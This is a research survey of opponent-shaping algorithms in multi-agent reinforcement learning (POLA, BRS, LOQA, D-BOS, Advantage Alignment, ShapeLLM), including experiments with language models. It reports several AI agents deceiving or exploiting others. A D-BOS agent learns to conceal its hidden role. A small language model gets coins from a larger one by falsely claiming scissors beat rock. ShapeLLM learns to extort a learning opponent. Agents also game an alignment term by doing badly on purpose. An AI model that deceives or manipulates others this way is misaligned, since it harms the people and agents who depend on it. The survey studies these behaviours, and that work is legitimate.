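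One result favours POLA, which averaged −0.03 against an opponent that always defects, while BRS averaged −0.11 and an agent that never retaliates would get −0.31. By this measure POLA retaliates harder, but it retaliated less often than BRS when the two played each other. When a BRS agent defected against a POLA agent that had just cooperated, the POLA agent retaliated on its next turn in 22 of 72 cases. In the reverse situation, BRS agents retaliated in 798 of 950 cases. POLA agents also opened with cooperation only 56% of the time, compared with more than 99% for BRS. POLA's good score against a constant defector therefore seems to come partly from defecting readily in general.

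The planner is a fair test of whether an agent can be exploited, but BRS trains for this kind of opponent and POLA doesn't. The planner also only approximates a best response, so even when it cooperates fully, another opponent might do better by defecting.

### A shared reward by another route

In the third training step of BRS, the agent plays against itself and updates its policy to raise its return, counting the moves of both copies as its own. Aghajohari and colleagues added this step because agents trained only against the detective learned to exploit its rationality.

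Without the self-play step, the IPD agents learned what the paper calls cynic tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies the other player after that. Over six rounds, a cynic gets −5 against a partner that always cooperates, and the partner gets −8. But two cynics defect in every round and get −12 each. When the researchers computed returns exactly instead of sampling them, the agents learned extortion, as M-FOS had against its own best-responding opponent. In the Coin Game, agents trained without self-play scored well against the planner at its expense, exploited unconditional cooperators and failed to cooperate with copies of themselves.

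Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game the self-play step is equivalent to training both players on the sum of their rewards. When the same policy plays both sides, both have the same expected return, so any change to the policy that raises one side's return also raises the total. In a symmetric zero-sum game the total is always zero, so the step has no effect.

Using a shared reward is awkward because Cooijmans and colleagues had rejected shared rewards in *Meta-Value Learning*, and all three of that paper's authors also worked on BRS. *Best Response Shaping* warns that training both players on their collective return in the IPD leads to constant cooperation, which a defector can exploit. It defends the shared reward as only one part of the training. An agent that cooperated unconditionally would lose heavily to the detective, so the self-play step mainly helps to select,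 among policies that retaliate, those that also cooperate with copies of themselves. The results are consistent with this, since BRS agents lose much less to a constant defector than unconditional cooperators do.

But the objection that such agents cooperate for the wrong reasons still has some merit. BRS agents that learned from self-interest alone did not cooperate with each other, whereas MeVa agents cooperated in the IPD without any shared reward. The proof also depends on the game being symmetric. If the players had different roles or payoffs, a designer would have to decide explicitly how much each player's reward should count.

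### LOQA replaces the detective with a formula

BRS is expensive to train. Each Coin Game run took 48 hours on half of an A100 graphics processor, and the detective had to simulate games before every move. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, do without the detective. They assume that the opponent's policy is approximately a softmax over its Q-values, where Q₂(s, b) is the return the opponent can expect after taking action b in state s:

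π₂(b | s) ≈ exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

The sum runs over all the opponent's possible actions b′. Suppose cooperating and defecting both have a Q-value of −1 for the opponent, so that it cooperates half the time. If the agent begins to retaliate and the Q-value of defecting drops to −2, the predicted probability of cooperating rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The prediction also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times larger, the same retaliation would raise the probability to more than 99.99%.

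A LOQA agent uses games it has already played to estimate how its behaviour affects the opponent's return, without needing to know how the opponent learns. For each move the opponent made, LOQA adds up the discounted rewards the opponent received from then on. This sum, Q̂₂, depends on the agent's later moves, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can estimate its gradient with respect to the agent's parameters. In the softmax, LOQA uses Q̂₂ as the value of the move the opponent made and takes the other moves' values from a trained network, treating them as constants. The resulting predicted policy, π̂₂, responds to changes in the agent's behaviour.

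The agent then follows the direction

average over games of Σₜ A₁(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ∇₁ [log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ)]

where A₁ is the agent's advantage, roughly how much better things turned out for it than it expected in that state. The first logarithm again gives an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. The second is the shaping term, and because only the chosen move's value can change, its gradient is

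∇₁ log π̂₂(b | s) = (1 − π̂₂(b | s)) ∇₁Q̂₂(s, b)

If the opponent takes a coin of the agent's colour, A₁ is negative, and the update changes the agent's later behaviour so that taking the coin earns the opponent less. In practice, the agent learns to retaliate. If the opponent leaves the coin alone, A₁ is positive and the agent learns to reward that choice. The factor in front shrinks towards zero as a move becomes certain, because encouraging it further would gain little.

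In the IPD, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, but its probabilities of cooperating never reached 0 or 1. Aghajohari and colleagues say this is because a softmax can never assign a probability of exactly 1, and because once both players always cooperate, the agent sees too few defections to keep practising retaliation.

Lee and colleagues had trouble reproducing this policy for their 2026 tournament. They required the right pattern of cooperation in at least two of three runs. The pattern appeared in one run of their version based on the paper and in none with the released code, so they left LOQA out. Three runs are too few to say how often LOQA fails, but the result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

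### LOQA in the Coin Game

In the Coin Game, LOQA's ten seeds averaged 0.30 when playing against themselves, where full cooperation gives about 0.35 in this paper's measurements. Against a constant defector they averaged −0.05, close to POLA's −0.03. Training took two hours on an A100, compared with eight for POLA. The saving is plausible, since LOQA simulates no learning steps and needs no second derivatives. An appendix gives 15 minutes for LOQA, perhaps because the ten-seed runs used smaller batches of games.

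These scores are similar to those of BRS, but the LOQA paper has no equivalent of the tree-search test. It shows that LOQA agents cooperate with themselves and resist constant defection, as POLA agents often did. Whether a patient opponent could exploit LOQA agents remains untested.

LOQA also trains by self-play and against up to 10,000 stored earlier versions of the agent. Removing either self-play or the stored versions made the agents somewhat less cooperative with themselves and easier for an opponent that always defects to exploit, but neither was essential. The update credits each copy's moves only with that copy's own advantage, so LOQA's self-play doesn't introduce a shared reward as BRS's does.

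Aghajohari and colleagues then enlarged the grid from 3 × 3 squares up to 7 × 7. On a larger grid an agent needs more moves to retaliate, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. They ran three seeds per method and multiplied returns by the greatest possible distance to a coin, to make them comparable across grids. Their strictest standard required agents to earn a scaled return of at least 0.2 with each other and at least −0.2 against an agent that always defects. Every LOQA run met it on grids up to 6 × 6, and two of three did on 7 × 7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. LOQA also reached the easier standards at least ten times faster.

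The gap is large, but the comparison favours LOQA in some ways. The strict standard was set high because LOQA did so well on large grids. POLA and M-FOS kept their published settings for every grid size, while LOQA kept its small-grid settings except for a larger batch size. The standard is also less strict than it sounds. On the 3 × 3 grid, it is about 0.1 per move, less than a third of what full cooperation would bring.

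LOQA can't be expected to shape an opponent whose choices don't follow its Q-values, and it works only with a limited set of distinct actions. The main experiments also use the opponent's real Q-values, although the researchers say an agent could use its own estimates instead. In the slides for their conference talk, *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) add that an agent sometimes doesn't know its opponent's rewards. They also list games with more than two players and more complex environments, such as Diplomacy, as unsolved.

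### Is the Coin Game a good test?

Much of the evidence for POLA, BRS and LOQA comes from the Coin Game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), who introduced SHAPER in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, argue that the game is a poor test of long interactions. They found that their memoryless version of the Good Shepherd did about as well there as SHAPER, which keeps a memory across a whole series of games. Against naive learners, the Good Shepherd earned 5.44 per game and SHAPER earned 4.63.

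Khan and colleagues explain that an agent without memory can still punish a past defection because the board often shows what has just happened. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, then both agents almost certainly went for the same coin and a new one appeared on top of them. In a harder game, where agents see only part of the grid and collect resources before they interact, SHAPER earned 22.44 and the Good Shepherd 16.16.

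They raise a second problem with tests in which a trained shaper meets a beginner. The shaper can collect every coin before the beginner reaches it, which stops the beginner from learning anything. A high score may then reflect skill at moving around the grid rather than at shaping. This matters for M-FOS, but much less for BRS and LOQA, whose tests had finished agents play each other and fixed strategies.

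The point about memory applies to both methods. Their agents have recurrent networks that can remember earlier moves, but success in the Coin Game doesn't show that they need them. The clues may differ somewhat, because Khan and colleagues' version replaces each coin with another of the same colour, while the POLA version that BRS uses has a single coin on the board at a time. LOQA's larger grids test whether an agent can carry out a longer retaliation, but not whether it can remember a defection that has left no trace. The results still show that BRS and LOQA can learn reciprocity with neural networks when cooperation takes several moves, but they are only weak evidence about games in which an agent must keep track of a partner's conduct over a long time.

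### Shaping beliefs instead of Q-values

An agent can also influence others by changing what they believe about it. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies this idea to games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. LOQA changes how much an action is worth to the opponent, while the paper's method, D-BOS, changes how likely the other players think the agent is to have a particular role.

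The agent assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be loyal or a spy, and the player then does something that a loyal player would do 60% of the time and a spy 20% of the time. The observer should now be 75% confident that the player is loyal. This update can be written as a softmax, so the agent can differentiate through several updates in a row. A separate network estimates how valuable the resulting beliefs are for the agent's own reward. Sane and colleagues don't reward deception directly, so the agent learns to conceal or reveal its role depending on which earns it more reward.

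In Avalon, D-BOS won 55.7% of games when it modelled each observer's viewpoint separately, compared with 34.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.3% for an older method that rewards deception at every step. In Rescue-the-General, a six-player game with a hidden assassin, D-BOS won 20.5% of games when it looked three belief updates ahead. This was about twice the rate of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty was large. When D-BOS looked five updates ahead, it won 6.6% of games. Sane and colleagues attribute this drop to errors in the agent's model of what others believe, which build up with every step.

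D-BOS gained little in a version of the Coin Game with hidden roles and three observers. Its best setting averaged −4.23, against −4.96 for ordinary reinforcement learning, with a standard error of 0.85. The roles changed too often, and picking up coins revealed too little about them, for beliefs to matter much. Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with LOQA, and they left out LOLA and M-FOS because they judged that running them in these games would take too much computation. They tested D-BOS only with players that had trained alongside it, so it is unclear whether it can shape the beliefs of players it has not trained with.

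## 2024 to 2026: Advantage Alignment and its use with language models

A LOQA agent must differentiate a prediction of its opponent's policy, and the prediction works only for a limited set of distinct actions. Duque, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and four co-authors removed the prediction in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Their agent uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning update with one number changed. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, and Mila's *Juan Duque* page lists it as an oral presentation.

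### From LOQA's shaping term to a modified advantage

An ordinary learner makes a move more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. LOQA adds a shaping term. With the discount factor γ written out, it is the average over games of

Σₜ γᵗ A₁(t) ∇₁ log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ)

where A₁(t) is the agent's advantage at time t and π̂₂ is the opponent's predicted policy. As in LOQA, suppose the opponent chooses each action b with a probability proportional to exp(βQ₂(s, b)), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The logarithm of that probability is βQ₂(s, b) minus a normalising term, which is the same for every action. The agent's advantages in any state average zero, so the normalising term contributes nothing on average. Without it, the shaping term becomes

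β Σₜ γᵗ A₁(t) ∇₁Q₂(sₜ, bₜ)

The gradient of Q₂ measures how the agent's policy affects what the opponent earns after its move. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, turns this into a sum over the agent's later moves, each weighted by the opponent's advantage A₂ at that moment. (The derivation leaves out the effect on the opponent's immediate reward.) The shaping term now consists of products of an earlier A₁ and a later A₂. Collecting the products that belong to the same move gives the modified advantage:

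A\*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t)

The sum in brackets is a fading record of whether the game has gone better or worse for the agent than it expected. A₂(t) measures how good the current moves are for the opponent. The sign of their product determines what the extra term does:

| The agent's past advantages | The current move's effect on the opponent | The extra term makes the move |
|---|---|---|
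| Positive | Good | More likely |
| Positive | Bad | Less likely |
| Negative | Good | Less likely |
| Negative | Bad | More likely |

Suppose βγ is 0.9 and a move would benefit both players, with A₁ = 0.2 and A₂ = 0.5. If the agent's past advantages sum to −0.8, A\* is 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.16, so the agent learns to avoid a move it would otherwise have made. If they sum to +0.8, A\* is 0.56, and the agent learns to make the move more readily than it would from self-interest alone.

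The agent needs a second value network to estimate A₂, and training that network requires the opponent's rewards. Like LOQA, Advantage Alignment needs no simulated learning steps or second derivatives, and a Coin Game run took 30 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. It also handles continuous actions, such as a bid of any size, for which LOQA's softmax would require an intractable integral. Because the method changes only the advantage, the researchers could use A\* in PPO, as they did in their largest experiment.

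### What the theorems establish

"Advantage Alignment Algorithms" proves that if the opponent's policy is a softmax over its Q-values, LOQA's shaping term has the same form as Advantage Alignment's, with one extra factor. LOQA multiplies each past advantage by the probability that the opponent would have chosen a different move, a factor that comes from the gradient of the softmax.

The theorem about LOLA needs the stronger assumption that the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, across all states and actions, are perpendicular to each other and have length one, so that learning about one action leaves the others unchanged. No policy meets this condition exactly, because the probabilities in each state must add to one.

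The proof also starts from the wrong term. LOLA's correction multiplies ∇₂V₁ by ∇₁∇₂V₂, whereas the proof multiplies ∇₂V₂ by ∇₁∇₂V₁, the part of the full gradient that LOLA omits. Swapping the players would still produce products of their advantages, so the link to LOLA is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that the two updates are equivalent.

The last theorem is that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, sets of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In equilibrium, all the actions a player uses are equally good for it, since otherwise it would use only the better ones. These actions therefore have zero advantage, so both parts of A\* are zero and the policies don't change.

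This argument works if the players don't randomise, but has a gap if they do. A player's advantages are then zero only when averaged over the other player's moves, while the update uses the advantages of particular pairs of moves. In repeated Chicken, for example, it is a Nash equilibrium for each driver to swerve at random with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between swerving and going straight. But a driver who went straight while the other swerved did better than average in that round, and swerving in the next would help the other driver. If the driver's policy depends on the last round, the extra term makes the driver swerve more often after such a round, which moves the policy away from the equilibrium.

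Even where it holds, the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium of the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), so two agents that have learned to always defect will keep doing so. The theorem also doesn't establish which equilibrium agents will reach from a random start, or whether they will return to it after a small disturbance.

The evidence for cooperation is experimental. In a 16-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents trained from ten random seeds learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they did about as well as LOQA agents, cooperating with copies of themselves and resisting exploitation by agents that always defect.

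### Bargaining and harvesting apples

The Negotiation Game tests the method with continuous actions. Two agents divide several items that they value differently, and each proposes how much of every item to take, from 0 to 5. If an agent values an item at v and proposes p, and the other proposes q, the first agent earns vp / max(5, p + q). The researchers made the values public because Advantage Alignment agents use the opponent's value function in training and would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO agents.

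Suppose one agent values two items at 5 and 1, and the other values them at 1 and 5. A cooperator proposes 5 for the item it values more and 1 for the other, while a defector proposes 5 for both. Two cooperators earn 4.33 each, and two defectors earn 3.00 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4.67 and the cooperator earns 2.67. The payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma.

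Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them because they never learned to retaliate. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with their own copies and resisted exploitation by constant defectors. In a sample game, they defected at first and gradually moved towards cooperation. Training was unstable, so the researchers used the version of each agent that had earned the most during training, not the last one. The results show that the method can find good policies in this game, but not that it reliably keeps them.

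The largest test was Commons Harvest, a game from the Melting Pot suite of multi-agent environments. Seven players eat apples from six patches of bushes. An apple regrows only if others remain nearby, so greedy players can permanently deplete a patch. Each player sees only raw pixels of its surroundings and can zap the others. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters.

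Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, on a scale where a random agent scores 0. The best baselines were ordinary PPO and a prosocial version of Melting Pot's actor-critic agent, which each averaged 0.94. PPO with summed rewards averaged 0.39. Following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, the researchers chose the best of ten training runs and evaluated it 100 times. The score therefore reflects the best run rather than a typical one.

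In the winning policy, where the weight β was 1, each agent guarded a bush, zapped anyone who came near and ate with moderate restraint. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At 2, most produced agents that moved around fixed paths and left some apples on every bush. This last policy earned the group the most reward, but greedy outsiders could exploit it and it scored poorly in the evaluation.

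### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Language models start with some cooperative habits from their training, so it was unclear whether they would learn to defect as small networks do. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that they do. The authors include Aghajohari, Duque and Courville, but not Cooijmans. The team trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each with at most about 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games, and all the models became greedy.

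One game was an IPD with the actions renamed A and B, so that a model could not simply recall the famous game. Another, Split No-Comm, was a written version of the Negotiation Game with hats, books and balls. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. In each round, each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each, then propose how many coins to take, and afterwards see each other's hands. Their combined payoff is highest if they tell the truth and give all the coins to the winner, but either player can gain by taking more.

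To use Advantage Alignment with language models, Piche and colleagues replaced the value networks, which tend to be unreliable for these models, with a comparison between games. They ran groups of games with the same random events and measured a player's advantage as its return minus the average return in the group's other games. They also stored earlier versions of the agent and used them as the opponent in half of the games.

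The table below gives average rewards per round for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, over eight training runs. Where the two players' rewards differ, the reward of the player named first is listed first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained on both players' summed rewards, and the greedy agents were models trained on their own rewards.

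| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy agents, but they also earned more than the unconditional cooperators they played. In both Trust-and-Split and Split No-Comm, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which partly explains the difference. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split scored like ordinary greedy agents, the other six earned about 43 against cooperators that earned about 44, so those six did not exploit their partners. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives 131 for the successful agents and 114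 for the cooperators, so even the successful agents seem to have taken advantage of partners that never retaliate.

Piche and colleagues also trained ordinary learners against fixed opponents in Trust-and-Split. A learner based on the small Qwen model began to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Similar tricks also worked on GPT-5 nano in a single run. Both opponents date from 2025 and used little reasoning in this test, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate.

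Every run without the alignment term became greedy. The other additions mattered only in some games. Agents became greedy in Split No-Comm without stored opponents, and they learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split without the group comparison. When the weight β was too large, agents could increase the alignment term by doing badly themselves, since two negative advantages have a positive product. The team tried one other model, Olmo3 7B, with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and all three runs broke down into malformed text.

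### Language models that learn to exploit

A month earlier, three researchers at University College London had used opponent shaping for the opposite purpose. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, they introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Their shaper plays five 20-round episodes in a row against an opponent that learns after each one. The shaper's prompt contains the last moves and a count of all earlier outcomes, and it updates its weights only after the fifth episode. It can therefore learn how its behaviour changes the opponent over several of the opponent's updates.

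In the IPD, two ordinary learners defected and earned 1 point each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, far less than the opponent could have secured by always defecting. This exploitation was more severe than the extortion MeVa learned, which left a naive learner about as well off as under mutual defection. The shaper reduced its cooperation early in training, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of the rest. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play did not produce this result.

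The same method helped both players when their interests were closer. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners averaged 1.30 and usually hunted hares. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. When the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate. The outcome therefore depended on the shaper's rewards, as it had with M-FOS.

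These experiments used one model with about 2 billion parameters, which chose each move with a single word or letter and could not negotiate. Neither this team nor Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment against ShapeLLM. The learners that failed to exploit Advantage Alignment agents faced fixed policies, whereas ShapeLLM exploits its opponent's continued learning. We therefore don't know how an Advantage Alignment agent that kept learning after deployment would fare against such a shaper.

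### Simulated investment, and a possible reason why the method works

In February 2026, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy in which five companies and three investors face climate risk over 100 years. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing emissions, and investors choose which companies to fund. Courville is also an author, but Cooijmans and Aghajohari are not.

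Duque and colleagues found that the standard simulator is hardly a social dilemma. Spending to cut emissions achieved so little that even investors who cared almost exclusively about a company's environmental record didn't change the outcome. For a simplified version, they proved that a dilemma exists only when the effectiveness of spending falls within a certain range. Below that range nobody should spend, and above it selfish companies will spend anyway. They therefore made each dollar 70 times as effective.

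The original designers had calibrated the simulator so that $2.3 trillion a year would keep warming to 1.5°C. By the simulator's formula, the change cuts that amount to about $33 billion. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about how the algorithm handles a large, complicated dilemma than about climate policy.

In the modified game, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than any version of PPO. Its companies spent the least on reducing emissions, yet brought climate risk down to the lowest level the simulator allows. They shared the cost and spent mainly when risk was rising. PPO companies spent erratically and, according to Duque and colleagues, too much. Overspending is odd in a social dilemma, where selfish players should spend too little. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better timing and coordination rather than from overcoming the temptation to let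 others pay.

PPO agents trained on everyone's summed rewards also did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suspect that it becomes hard to tell whose action produced which reward when there are many players.

They also suggest a reason why Advantage Alignment finds cooperation. An agent's past advantages average zero if its value network is accurate. But while the agent is improving, the network lags behind and underestimates the agent's returns, so the advantages are positive on average. The extra term in A\* then gives positive weight to whatever benefits the other players. The agent therefore partly optimizes for their rewards early in training, and this bias fades as the network catches up.

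This would only partly explain how agents avoid settling into mutual defection. The bias is positive only while returns are rising, but early learning in the IPD often lowers both players' returns. If the bias worked only as a shared reward, it would also be hard to explain why Advantage Alignment did better than agents trained on summed rewards. In the language-model experiments, advantages averaged exactly zero within each group of games, so this bias was absent, yet most runs still learned to cooperate.
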